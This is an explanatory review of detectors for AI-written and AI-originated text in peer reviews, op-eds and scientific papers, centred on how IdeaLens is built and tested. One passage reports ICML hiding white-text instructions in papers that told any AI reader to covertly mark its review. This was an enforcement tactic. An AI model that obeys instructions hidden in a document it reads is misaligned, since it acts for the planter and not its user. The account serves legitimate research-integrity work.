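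NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 false accusations. The number would be that high only if every reviewer had used AI for polishing, because Pangram flagged none of the untouched human reviews. Even if reviewers polished only 10,000 reviews with AI and let it write another 2,000, roughly one accusation in seven would be false. At the rates in this study, Pangram would catch about 1,970 of the AI-written reviews but also flag about 310 of the polished ones, which are permitted.

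A complete ban avoids most of these false accusations, but a detector can miss many reviewers who break the ban by polishing. Pangram classed about 75% of the polished reviews as human. GPTZero missed only about 10% of the polished reviews, but it also flagged 1% of the untouched human reviews.

Polishing can also add to a review's content. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new points when the prompt asked only for better grammar and clarity. This happened more often if the reviewer attached the paper, left out an instruction to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. A reviewer could therefore submit an AI's criticism without having asked for one. Conversely, when a model expanded a person's main points into a review, Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results "AI" on the harder set, although the central judgements were human. Saha and colleagues count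 these reviews as violations because the model was given the paper and told to elaborate, but they concede that "mixed" is the best description.

They also tried an approach similar to Sem-Detect's, comparing each review with 45 AI reviews of the same paper. It wrongly classed 4% to 8% of the polished reviews as AI-generated, depending on the measure of similarity, and 2% to 4% of the untouched ones. Sem-Detect did slightly better on polished reviews, but its error rate could still lead to hundreds of false accusations at a large conference.

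Saha and colleagues conclude that polishing-only rules are currently unenforceable. Their evidence supports this for an organiser who relies on a detector alone, at least with the versions available in early 2026. Other kinds of evidence can work for enforcement. ICML, for example, hid instructions in white text in the papers it sent out, telling any AI that read the file to leave a covert mark in its review. The organisers identified several hundred reviews this way and rejected submissions by reviewers who had broken the rules. But a reviewer who asked an AI for its opinion and rewrote it in their own words would probably leave no such mark.

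### The Druckenmiller op-ed

The same question came up over an op-ed that *The Wall Street Journal* published on 24 August 2026, in which the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interventions in the bond market. Pangram flagged it as AI-written. Welch (2026), in *Billionaire Admits Wall Street Journal Op-Ed Was Written Using AI*, reports that Druckenmiller told the news outlet NOTUS, "Of course I used AI," and compared it to using a calculator for maths problems.

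The *Journal* stood by Druckenmiller. Paul Gigot, its editorial page editor, said the question was whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author had the standing to make it. He added that "nobody can doubt that his op-ed is his genuine opinion", as Nover (2026) reported for *The Washington Post* in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*. The *Journal* hadn't told readers about the AI use and didn't add a note after Druckenmiller confirmed it.

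Some critics objected mainly to the lack of disclosure. The investor Jason Calacanis called it "unforgivable" not to disclose the use of AI in the first sentence. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, said that readers want to know if they are looking at a chatbot's writing. LoGiurato (2026) reports in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that the newspaper's union and some of its newsroom staff worried about the precedent. But the Bloomberg podcaster Joe Weisenthal pointed out that well-known people have long put their names to op-eds that underlings wrote, with little controversy.

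Gigot's defence conflates the claim that the op-ed gives Druckenmiller's genuine opinion with the claim that its argument is originally his. Druckenmiller could sincerely hold the opinion even if an AI had chosen the arguments for it. His long acquaintance with the *Journal* is good evidence that the opinion is genuine but weak evidence that the argument is original. Rajendhran and colleagues note that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. IdeaLens's flag on the op-ed doesn't provide that evidence either.

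Sincere agreement may be enough for an op-ed, since readers of a prominent investor's piece on bonds, for example, mainly want to know what the investor thinks. Scientific publishers require more. A biologist who presented an AI's hypothesis about coral as her own would break Springer Nature's rule, even if she fully believed the hypothesis and could defend it well to her colleagues.

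## How IdeaLens works

No large collection of documents has a reliable record of who came up with each idea. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore trained IdeaLens on labels for who wrote the text, after removing the wording from the documents.

### Borrowed labels

The documents come from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training language models. Three members of the IdeaLens team, Jenna Russell, John Wieting and Mohit Iyyer, had worked with researchers at Pangram on a separate project that labeled part of FineWeb with Pangram 3.3.2 and sorted it by topic and format. The formats come from WebOrganizer, a tool that *Organize the Web* (2025) introduced for showing what a collection of web pages contains and rebalancing it.

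Rajendhran and colleagues used eight of WebOrganizer's 24 formats and set the minimum length of 500 words so that each document would hold enough ideas to judge. They kept a document only if Pangram had labelled it entirely human or entirely AI, and threw out the mixed ones, because it's unclear whose ideas those contain. This left 1,001,145 documents:

- 842,301 for training, 56% of them with an AI label (58.7% in academic writing)
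- 29,975 for choosing the best version of the model during training
- 80,000 for setting the threshold, all with a human label
- 48,869 for testing, about half with each label

These are *silver labels*, meaning that another detector produced them and nobody checked who wrote or planned each page. To use them for ideas, Rajendhran and colleagues assume that a document's ideas and prose usually have the same source. That's a fair guess for most web pages. People who write every sentence of a blog post themselves have usually decided what to say in it, and a page written entirely by AI often began as a short prompt.

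A detector trained on these labels and the original text would become a copy of Pangram. Suppose that AI-written product reviews tend to use the word "seamless" and to mention no drawbacks. A network trained on the full text can predict the label from "seamless" without using the missing drawbacks. If it is trained on neutral summaries instead, the word is gone, so it has to predict the same labels from the content, and the missing drawbacks are one of the few clues left. Rajendhran and colleagues compare this to an earlier computer vision experiment that altered the textures in photographs so that an image classifier would have to rely on shapes.

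IdeaLens and Pangram have close ties. Pangram's version 3 series uses the method from *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), which Iyyer also co-wrote, and Pangram gave the IdeaLens project research credits. One small group of people therefore contributed to the labels, the new detector and its main competitor, though this doesn't make the labels any worse.

### From a document to an outline

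First, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, reads the document and assigns it to one of the 24 formats. IdeaLens drops documents outside the chosen eight. Each format has its own list of *discourse roles*, the jobs that a passage can do, because a short story, for example, needs different roles from a product review.

Rajendhran and colleagues used an AI to draw up these lists. For academic writing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first proposed 44 roles from a description of the format, without seeing any examples. It then labelled every item in the outlines of 200 academic documents, half written by humans and half by AI, and added a new role when none fitted, which brought the total to 67. Finally, it merged near-duplicates. Roles that covered fewer than 1% of items went into an "Other" category, leaving 52 roles. The nonfiction list grew from 40 roles to 51, then shrank to 42. The list for personal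 "about" pages grew the most, from 22 roles to 269, before shrinking to 62.

Each role has a definition, a test for when to use it, a list of roles it is easily confused with, and sample passages. In nonfiction, for example, "Evidence" covers facts that help a reader assess another claim, while "Illustration" covers a case or analogy that makes a broader point clearer. In an essay about coral, a survey of bleached reefs could be either, depending on how the writer uses it.

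In a second AI step, Gemini 3.7 Flash or the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the outline. The model receives the document, the list of roles and six complete sample documents with outlines by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It is instructed to write an outline from which a competent writer could produce an equivalent document, using its own words but keeping any names, numbers, dates and quotations that matter to the content. For academic documents in the training data, an extracted item averages 26 words, so a 16-item outline has a little over 400 words for a typical document of about 1,050. This is closer to a dense summary than a list of headings, and it can keep much of the detail in a short piece.

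Rajendhran and colleagues chose the two Gemini models after comparing 12 set-ups on 198 documents, with Claude Fable 5's outlines as the standard. All 12 captured nearly everything in the standard outlines and differed mainly in how finely they divided it. The sample documents mattered more than the choice of model. With six sample documents, Gemini 3.7 Flash's agreement with the standard rose from 0.66 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It then matched Gemini 3.1 Pro at about a third of the cost.

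They point out that this comparison measures agreement with one AI's outlines, which could be wrong. If the models all treat a certain kind of caveat as too minor to list, IdeaLens will always miss it, and the comparison's scores would not show the omission. As a side effect, the samples led Gemini 3.7 Flash to copy more from the document. The share of words in its outlines that came from copied phrases rose from 2.6% to 7.8%.

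### Taking out the wording

An outline item could copy a human writer's unusual phrasing, and IdeaLens could learn to recognize that phrasing instead of the idea. To prevent this, Gemini 3.1 Pro paraphrased every outline in the training data without seeing the source document. It was instructed to rewrite each item from its meaning in plain, neutral language, so that different versions of the same outline would end up with the same wording. It was also instructed not to add, remove, strengthen or weaken any claim, and to keep proper nouns, numbers, dates, technical terms and quotations unchanged.

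The *Wall Street Journal* op-ed over which Druckenmiller and his critics argued shows what this does to a text. Its outline has 17 items, beginning with an account of the US Treasury's announcement that it would buy back more of its long-term bonds. These are the central phrases of three items before and after the paraphrase:

| Role and subject | Extracted outline | Paraphrased outline |
|---|---|---|
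| Evaluation: what the market made of the larger buybacks | "an attempt at price management rather than liquidity support" | "a mechanism for controlling prices instead of providing liquidity" |
| Background: where the caps on bond yields from 1942 to 1951 led | "inflationary price control and prolonged financial repression" | "extended periods of capital restriction and inflationary market manipulation" |
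| Claim: what would work better than buybacks | "a credible fiscal reform package would lower long-term yields far more effectively" | "an authentic budgetary overhaul would reduce extended borrowing rates much more successfully" |

The first and third items keep their meaning, but in clumsier English. The second has changed slightly in meaning. Economists use "financial repression" for policies that hold interest rates down so that a government can borrow cheaply, whereas "capital restriction" sounds like a limit on moving money. The prompt should have protected "financial repression" as a technical term. Scientific writing is full of such terms, so the paraphrases may be less accurate for academic documents than for most others, though one error in one op-ed doesn't prove this.

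The outline also contains things that few people would call ideas. For example, item 17 records that Druckenmiller is chairman and chief executive of Duquesne Family Office. Names and job titles pass through both AI steps unchanged, and IdeaLens can use them like any other content in the outline.

To check that the original wording was gone, Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on the original text, extracted outline and paraphrased outline of 1,000 test documents, half with each label. They calculated AUROC by treating the labels from Pangram 3.3.2 as correct.

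| Detector | What it read | Share of text judged human, in documents with a human label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | Original document | 98.7% | 0.935 |
| Pangram 4 | Extracted outline | 8.5% | 0.878 |
| Pangram 4 | Paraphrased outline | 0.3% | 0.733 |
| IdeaLens | Paraphrased outline | – | 0.995 |

By the last stage, Pangram 4 rates nearly every human document's outline as AI. On the same outlines, IdeaLens still separates human from AI documents almost perfectly. Its average score is 4.9% for documents labeled human and 96.7% for those labeled AI.

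This is good evidence that the human authors' phrasing has gone, but it is not conclusive. An AI wrote all the outlines, so Pangram 4 correctly labels their prose as AI-generated. The layout may also contribute, since Masrour and colleagues warn that the earlier Pangram 3.3 is more likely to wrongly flag bullet lists and templated text. The AUROC of 0.733 is well above the 0.5 of pure guessing, so something in the paraphrased outlines still helps Pangram 4 rank them. That could be leftover wording, or content if Pangram's network has learned something about content too. IdeaLens was trained on outlines like these and Pangram 4 presumably wasn't, so IdeaLens might also pick up faint traces of wording that Pangram 4 misses.

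Counting shared phrases is a more direct way to check how much of the original wording remains. Only 0.8% of the five-word sequences in a paraphrased outline also occur in the original document, compared with 3.6% for the extracted outline. Documents with mixed authorship are a stronger test, because a detector that relied on leftover wording would misclassify them. IdeaLens flagged only 7% of the documents that an AI wrote from a person's full outline.

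Rajendhran and colleagues also checked that paraphrasing had preserved the outlines' meaning. They used an OpenAI model to convert each outline into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.93 between an extracted outline and its own paraphrase, and 0.39 between outlines of different documents with the same format and label. When they compared individual items, 99.2% of the extracted items were closer to their own paraphrase than to any other item's. So the paraphrases kept each document's subject matter and its separate points, though a measure this coarse probably wouldn't detect a dropped "may" or the change to "financial repression".

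IdeaLens was trained on paraphrased outlines, but when it judges a new document, it uses the extracted outline without paraphrasing it. The paraphrase was needed only in training, to stop IdeaLens from learning to rely on style by linking copied phrases to a label. Skipping it rarely changes the verdict, which was the same with either version of the outline for 98.6% of 10,000 test documents, and saves more than two cents per document.

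### IdeaLens and its control model

IdeaLens is a modified version of Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, an NVIDIA language model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The model receives the outline, with one item per line and its role in brackets, and an instruction to answer "human" or "ai". Training raises the probability of the answer that matches Pangram's label. The score is the probability the model assigns to "ai".

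Retraining all 30 billion parameters would be expensive, so Rajendhran and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights as they are and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the new model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much narrower tables, $r$ is their width and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Here $r$ is 64 and $\alpha$ is 32. The model went through the training documents once.

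ProseLens had the same training as IdeaLens, with the same base model, documents and labels, but it read the original text instead of an outline. Their prompts differ only in the words that name the input. If Rajendhran and colleagues had compared IdeaLens only with Pangram 4, any difference might have come from the network, the training data or the way each company or team sets its threshold. ProseLens rules out these explanations because only its input differs from that of IdeaLens. When an AI wrote documents from a person's full outline, ProseLens flagged 86.5% of them and IdeaLens 6.8%, so the gap must come from IdeaLens reading an outline instead of the original text.

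Turning a document into an outline removes the wording, but it also halves the amount of text, adds role labels and relies on Gemini's selection of details. The comparison with ProseLens can't show which of these changes accounts for the contrast between the two detectors. It does show that the training labels and the base model aren't enough to produce a detector of ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained a second pair of detectors on ModernBERT, a far smaller model with about 0.4 billion parameters, so it isn't peculiar to Nemotron.

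### Choosing the threshold

To set the threshold, Rajendhran and colleagues sorted IdeaLens's scores for the 80,000 human-labelled documents they had held out. About 800 of these score above the 86.3% threshold, which meets the 1% target.

The 1% is an equally weighted average over all eight formats, so one format could have a rate of 3% if the others had much lower rates. Rajendhran and colleagues also calculated a separate threshold for each format, but their main results use the common one.

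IdeaLens also missed its 1% target on the test documents, even though they come from the same corpus and formats. It flagged 2.6% of those labeled as human. There are more than 24,000 of these, so chance can't explain the difference.

Some of these flags may be correct. The documents in the corpus date from 2024 to 2026, and Rajendhran and colleagues think some of those labeled human are AI text that Pangram missed. For a cleaner check, they ran IdeaLens on 10,000 web pages from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged one (0.01%).

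The same problem could affect the threshold. If just 1% of the 80,000 "human" documents were actually AI-generated, and IdeaLens gave them the highest scores, those 800 documents would be the only ones above the threshold. The threshold would then be much stricter than a true 1% rate requires, so IdeaLens would wrongly flag fewer human authors but miss more AI ideas. The result for the 2019 pages fits this explanation, though those pages may also differ from recent ones in other ways.

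### What the op-ed's score means

IdeaLens gave the op-ed a score of 98.3%, well above the threshold. The op-ed appeared in August 2026 and the training corpus ends in June, so it can't have been in the training data. Rajendhran and colleagues are right not to treat the score as direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote the piece, because IdeaLens learned to predict from a document's outline whether Pangram 3.3.2 labels the document AI. Its training included no confirmed examples of an AI's ideas. The score therefore estimates how probable the AI label would be for a document with this outline in the training collection, where 56% of documents have that label. It is also an estimate of who had the ideas only if whoever wrote the prose usually had the ideas too.

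The score also covers all 17 items in the outline together, so it can't show where any one item came from. For example, one item mentions Druckenmiller's earlier warnings about government spending and his criticism of officials who failed to lock in low borrowing rates. He may have supplied that point himself, or an AI may have known his public record and added it.

### Errors in the labels

Some of the labels are wrong about the prose, though Pangram's own figures suggest that this is rare for clear cases. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.02% of 62,971 English academic texts written by humans and missed practically none of 48,443 AI-generated ones. They also report one error in 600 human academic texts that had been through Google Translate, a type of text on which Pangram acknowledged a slight increase in false positives.

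Outside tests suggest that Pangram misses AI text more often than it wrongly flags human text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* found that Pangram classed a quarter to nearly a half of AI-rewritten abstracts as human, but wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. How much Pangram misses depends on its version. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) had GPT-5.4 write counterparts to 100 abstracts from 2010. Shortly after that model's release, Pangram 3.2 classed 66% of the counterparts as fully human. Version 3.3.2, which supplied IdeaLens's labels, did significantly better. But it came out in May 2026, and it may similarly miss text from any model that was new at the time. If so, IdeaLens would have learned to treat that model's ideas as human.

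A comparison with Pangram 4 points to errors in the other direction too. Rajendhran and colleagues drew 263 documents that Pangram 3.3.2 had labelled as AI from their test data, and Pangram 4 flagged only 73.4% of them. If version 4 is right, about a quarter of the AI labels are wrong, or at least overstated, because the documents contain much human prose. If version 3.3.2 is right, Pangram 4 misses far more AI text on the open web than the 0.34% its makers report. The figures don't show which version is right. Mixed documents seem a likely cause of the disagreement, since in the 1,000-document check the typical page with an AI label was about 88% AI according to Pangram 4, and version 3.3.2 may have counted many such pages as fully AI.

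IdeaLens agreed with the older labels, flagging 98.1% of the 263. This is expected from a model trained on those labels, and it doesn't show whether they are correct. No test on this corpus can show that. The 95.8% detection rate on the test documents, for example, measures IdeaLens's agreement with Pangram 3.3.2, which may be wrong.

Other labels correctly identify the source of the prose but not of the ideas. If our marine biologist had an AI write up her complete plan, Pangram would correctly label the paper AI, and IdeaLens would learn from a human idea labeled as AI. Throwing out mixed documents wouldn't remove this paper, because its prose is entirely AI-written.

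A model can learn from labels like these if the errors are spread evenly. Let $i$ be the probability that an outline's ideas came from an AI. Let $a$ be the chance of an AI label when the ideas are an AI's, and $b$ the chance of an AI label when they are a person's. The probability that a document with this outline has an AI label is then

$$a\,i + b\,(1-i) = b + (a-b)\,i$$

As long as $a$ is larger than $b$, and both are the same for all outlines, this rises whenever $i$ does. If $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.10, an outline with a 20% chance of AI ideas gets 0.27, and one with a 90% chance gets about 0.87. These numbers differ from the true probabilities, but their order is right, and a threshold depends only on the order. The best case for the approach is that a good model will still learn to rank documents by where their ideas came from, even if the labels are wrong fairly often.

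But $b$ is probably not the same for all outlines. Some people have an AI write for them much more often than others do, and they may write about different topics. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI help was about twice as common in biomedical papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers as in those from elsewhere. If a research topic mainly attracts authors who have an AI write up their results, $b$ might be 0.60 for that topic. An outline on that topic that almost certainly holds a person's ideas, with $i$ at 0.05, would then get about 0.62. An outline on another topic, where $b$ is 0.10 and the chance of AI ideas is 50%, would get about 0.53. The outline more likely to hold AI ideas would get the lower score, and more training data with the same fault wouldn't correct this.

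These values are invented, and Pangram labels a document entirely AI only when the signs of AI use go far beyond help with part of a paper. Nobody knows how large the effect is in IdeaLens. Rajendhran and colleagues list noisy labels first among their limitations and state that they neither measured how much these contribute to IdeaLens's errors nor tried to reduce them. Researchers could measure the effect by collecting a few hundred academic documents with chat logs or drafts that show who supplied what, then comparing error rates by topic and by the author's first language.

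### Costs, and reliance on other companies' models

Nearly all of the money went into the outlines, which cost $40,255 to extract and $26,173 to paraphrase, or about $66,400 in total. The authors calculated these sums from their usage logs, but an invoice for part of the work suggests that the total could be as high as $78,437. Making the lists of roles cost $116. Training IdeaLens cost $354, and training ProseLens cost $710 because full documents contain about twice as much text as outlines.

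Checking one new document of average length costs about 6 cents at standard prices. It costs about 3 cents if the user can wait for batch processing, and just under 2 cents in large batches that reuse the sample documents. Over 90% of the cost is for Gemini to extract the outline, mostly for the reasoning it produces before answering. ProseLens needs no outline and costs about a twentieth of a cent. Google's prices for the Gemini models double on 1 January 2027, which would bring the standard cost to about 12 cents. A journal with 1,000 submissions a year could easily afford that, although full papers would cost somewhat more because they are longer than the average web page.

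The reliance on Gemini is a bigger drawback than the price. Anyone can download IdeaLens, but using it as intended also requires Gemini, which Google can change or withdraw. An editor would have to send unpublished manuscripts to Google. Rajendhran and colleagues found that IdeaLens's verdicts barely changed when OpenAI's models made the outlines, so Gemini isn't essential. However, they didn't test any model that a journal could run on its own computers.

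IdeaLens can take a document's original text instead of an outline. This avoids the problem, but IdeaLens then loses much of its ability to distinguish ideas from wording. A free outline extractor would be better. The team has published its million documents with their outlines, which is enough to train an extractor, but has left that work to others or to a later project.

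## What the tests show for scientific writing

Most of the evidence on scientific writing is in the appendix to the IdeaLens preprint, where Rajendhran and colleagues report tests on research proposals, abstracts and peer reviews. IdeaLens usually recognised a scientist's own content after an AI had reworded it, and it caught most reviews that an AI had written from scratch. But they report no result showing whether it can find an AI's hypothesis in a paper that a person researched and wrote, which a tool would have to do to reveal where a paper's inspiration came from.

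Two larger sets of test data are of little use for judging detection in scientific writing. The web documents that the team held back for testing include 6,264 pieces of academic writing, but the preprint gives one detection rate and one false positive rate for all eight formats together. Several outside collections mix scientific text with news, essays or fiction, and the preprint doesn't report the scientific results separately there either.

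### Research proposals

The proposals come from AI-Researcher, a collection that Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto built to compare an AI's research ideas with those of experts in language processing. IdeaLens flagged 93 of the 97 proposals with AI ideas (95.9%) and labelled 43 of the 48 with expert ideas as human (89.6%).

IdeaLens's result on the proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pangram 4, a prose detector, did about as well. It flagged all 97 of the AI's proposals and labelled 42 of the 48 expert ones human (87.5%). Rajendhran and colleagues class the expert proposals as human ideas in AI prose, but if an AI had written that prose, Pangram 4 should have flagged nearly all of these proposals.

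The AI probably changed little of the experts' wording. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, uses the same proposals. It counts any human text that has passed through an AI as AI prose, even if the AI changed very little. In the lightest edits in another of its collections, the AI changed a median of 2% of the words. If the edits to the expert proposals were similarly light, each proposal's ideas and most of its words came from the same source, and either kind of detector could sort the proposals.

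The results on these proposals therefore show no advantage in reading ideas. IdeaLens classified one more expert proposal correctly than Pangram 4, but four fewer AI proposals. The sample is also small, and with 5 errors in 48, the true false positive rate for such proposals could plausibly be from about 5% to 22%.

### Abstracts

The two detectors disagree much more about abstracts. The test uses the collection from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, in which an AI refined or regenerated abstracts from before 2016. IdeaLens flagged 8.2% of the resulting abstracts, Pangram 4 flagged 96.4%, and ProseLens, the control model that reads the original text, flagged 83.9%. (Pangram's rate of 64% in the original study was for lightly edited abstracts only.) IdeaLens flagged one of 289 abstracts that no AI had changed.

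On this evidence, an editor who allows authors to polish their abstracts with AI would clearly prefer IdeaLens, but it would still wrongly flag about one reworked abstract in twelve. That rate depends heavily on the threshold, and it rose to 16.1% when Rajendhran and colleagues used a separate threshold for each format.

The collection contains no abstracts with AI ideas, so it can't show how many such abstracts IdeaLens would catch. A detector that labelled every abstract as human would get a perfect score. Nearly all the abstracts are also shorter than 500 words, the minimum length in IdeaLens's training data.

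In the same collection, Pangram 4 flagged only 9.0% of the abstracts after a "humanizer" had disguised the AI's wording, as expected if the humanizer worked. IdeaLens's rate also fell, from 8.2% to 0.9%, which is harder to explain. If the humanizer had changed only the wording, IdeaLens should have flagged about as many abstracts as before. Either the humanizer also changed some of the content, or IdeaLens still responds to something in how an AI phrases an abstract.

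The preprint also reports results for 86 AI-written academic pieces that use various techniques to avoid detection. IdeaLens caught 93.0% of them and Pangram 4 caught 96.5%. An AI supplied both the ideas and the words, so a prose detector is enough for this task.

### Peer reviews

The best evidence on scientific writing comes from tests on peer reviews. Rajendhran and colleagues used four collections of reviews, from the teams of Saha, Duarte, Chen and Sungduk Yu. The first three include both reviews that an AI wrote and human reviews that an AI then polished or rewrote. Both kinds have AI wording, so a detector can't separate them just by recognising AI prose.

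| Collection | AI reviews flagged by IdeaLens | AI reviews flagged by Pangram 4 | Reworked human reviews flagged by IdeaLens | Reworked human reviews flagged by Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 65% and 71% (two sets) | 98% and 99% | 0.6% | 58.7% |
| Duarte and colleagues | 71.4% | 75.7% | 8.2% | 77.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 92.1% | 96.3% | 12.2% | 61.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | 73.8% | 94.7% | – | – |

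On the reviews from Duarte and colleagues, Pangram 4 flagged slightly more of the human reviews that an AI had reworked than of the fully AI-generated ones. IdeaLens flagged the fully AI-generated reviews almost nine times as often as the reworked human ones. It must have detected a difference in content, since an AI had worded both groups.

Rajendhran and colleagues report a rate of 58.7% for Pangram 4 on the polished reviews from Saha and colleagues, who got about 3% in their own study. Saha and colleagues used an older version of Pangram and counted every "mixed" verdict as not AI, whereas Rajendhran and colleagues counted any passage that Pangram 4 labeled AI-assisted as half AI.

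IdeaLens flagged far more of the reworked reviews in some collections than in others, which may be partly because the prompts differed. Saha and colleagues found that an AI sometimes adds its own criticisms when a reviewer asks only for better grammar. If that happened often in the reviews from Chen and colleagues, some of the 12.2% flagged may contain a good deal of AI content, and those flags would be less clearly wrong. When an AI translated human reviews into Chinese and back, IdeaLens flagged only 0.1% of them.

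For reviews written without AI, IdeaLens had a false positive rate between 0% and 0.2% in all four collections. It flagged 2.6% of 504 expert reviews from AI-Researcher, but Pangram 4 flagged 2.4% of them and ProseLens 2.2%. These reviews date from after ChatGPT's release, so AI may have produced a few of them.

#### Why IdeaLens misses so many AI reviews

IdeaLens missed between 8% and 35% of the AI reviews, although its average detection rate for AI-written text of all kinds was 91.1%. Its eight training formats don't include peer reviews, so Gemini has to treat a review as another format, presumably academic writing or a user review. The unfamiliar format can't be the whole explanation for the misses, because ProseLens was trained on the same documents and caught at least 98.6% of the AI reviews in every collection.

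Part of the problem may be that an AI's review includes ideas from the paper it reviews. An AI that reviews our biologist's coral paper will probably summarise her hypothesis, name her reefs and repeat her measurements. These all go into the outline of the review, so the outline can contain many human ideas alongside the AI's own judgements. Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by removing the summary from each review before extracting the outline.

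With a separate, lower threshold for each format, IdeaLens's detection rate rose from 71.4% to 85.7% on the reviews from Duarte and colleagues, and from 92.1% to 97.1% on those from Chen and colleagues. IdeaLens also flagged more of the reworked human reviews (15.2% and 19.1%, respectively) and more of the expert reviews from AI-Researcher (12.1%, up from 2.6%).

IdeaLens worked better on reviews when it ran on the original text instead of an outline. On the reviews from Saha and colleagues, it detected 83% and 85% of the two AI sets and flagged only 0.2% of the polished human reviews. On the reviews from Duarte and colleagues, it detected 95.9% of the AI reviews and flagged 11.8% of the rewritten reviews. A conference could therefore get better results on reviews without paying for outlines or sending confidential text to Google. Using the original text fails badly when a person has written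 up an AI's ideas, so it wouldn't suit a search for AI-generated hypotheses in papers.

Sem-Detect, Duarte and colleagues' detector for reviews, also did better on their collection than IdeaLens did with outlines. It caught more of the AI reviews and mistook fewer of the polished reviews for AI. But the comparison favours Sem-Detect because it was trained on similar reviews, while IdeaLens was not trained on any of these collections.

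### Papers written from an AI's idea

The closest test of the claim about scientific ideas also comes from AI-Researcher. Si and colleagues had experts carry out research ideas from people and AI, then write papers about the results. The study was a randomised experiment with blind review, according to Papernotes' summary, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. An expert who tested an AI's idea was in much the same position as a biologist who gets a hypothesis about coral from an AI, tests it on a reef and writes the paper herself.

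Desai and colleagues kept 19 of these 43 papers for their own tests, all with human ideas and human prose, and left out documents that didn't clearly belong to one category. The other 24 presumably began with an AI's idea.

Rajendhran and colleagues class papers based on an AI's idea as mixed, so they give no detection rate for them. They compare average scores and report that IdeaLens places the mixed documents from four collections "between the two" clear cases. The preprint gives the averages for only one of the four, a collection of peer reviews, and refers readers to the project's code repository for the full comparison. IdeaLens flagged 96% of AI-Researcher's AI proposals and under 3% of its expert reviews, so almost any average for the papers based on an AI's idea would fit that description.

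Comparing the 24 papers with the other 19 would be more informative. Experts carried out the research for both groups, so the main difference should be where the original idea came from. A clearly higher average for the 24 would suggest that an AI's hypothesis remains detectable in the finished paper. If the averages were about the same, IdeaLens would probably be responding to what the experts added. With so few papers, only a large difference would be convincing.

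Any trace of an AI-generated idea in a finished paper may well be faint. Papernotes reports that AI ideas were rated higher than human ones as proposals, but their ratings for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more after the experts had carried them out. A paper has to report its experimental results, the comparisons that failed and the limits of the method, and the people who did the experiments supplied much of that content. IdeaLens could label such a paper human and be right about most of its outline, even though the hypothesis came from an AI.

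The only clean test of detecting AI ideas in human prose uses TwiceTold, a set of 50 short stories that people wrote from an AI's outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68% of them. Two months later, Desai and colleagues assembled 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, and the same 50 stories were still the only examples of AI ideas in human prose. Success with stories is a weak guide to science, because an AI can supply a story's whole plot, but a scientist who follows an AI's research plan still has to report what happened.

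### What the rates would mean for 1,000 manuscripts

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, all written by people, but an AI supplied the ideas for 100 of them. No test has measured the detection rate for such manuscripts, so this example uses the 68% rate for stories. At that rate, IdeaLens would catch 68 of the 100 and miss 32.

The number of wrong flags depends on how the other 900 authors wrote their papers. If $p$ is the share of manuscripts with AI ideas, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

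$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Here $p$ is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.68. The first two false positive rates in the table are averages over the preprint's test collections, most of which aren't scientific. The third is the rate for reworked abstracts.

| How the other 900 authors worked | False positive rate | Manuscripts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They wrote without AI | 0.6% | About 5 | 93% |
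| They all had an AI polish or write up their ideas | 5.3% | About 48 | 59% |
| The same, using the rate for abstracts | 8.2% | About 74 | 48% |

IdeaLens catches the same 68 manuscripts in every row, but a flag is much less reliable if the honest authors used AI for their wording. Most biomedical papers now contain some AI-assisted writing, so the first row probably overstates how reliable a flag would be at a biomedical journal. The other rows may understate it, because many authors use AI for only part of a paper, whereas these rates come from documents that often went through an AI in full.

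The 68% is also uncertain, even for stories, because it is based on only 50 of them. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 79%. Over that range, the share of correct flags in the second row would be between 53% and 62%. The number of AI-derived papers that IdeaLens misses would vary more, from 21 to 46.

IdeaLens might detect more of the 100 manuscripts with AI-generated ideas if an AI had also written them. At its average detection rate of 91.1% for AI-written text, it would flag about 91 of them. If the other 900 authors had used AI for their wording, roughly two-thirds of all flags would be correct. The results on peer reviews suggest that the detection rate could be lower for scientific text.

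### Ideas that people and AI form together

The calculation counts each manuscript's ideas as either a person's or an AI's, but neither label is correct for much joint work. The preprint gives only one detailed result on joint scientific work, for reviews in Saha and colleagues' collection that an AI expanded from a reviewer's main points. IdeaLens gave these reviews an average score of 68.5%, compared with 77.1% for reviews the AI wrote from the paper alone and 4.1% for human reviews the AI had polished. The expanded reviews averaged 89.8% on Pangram 4 and 99.3% on ProseLens.

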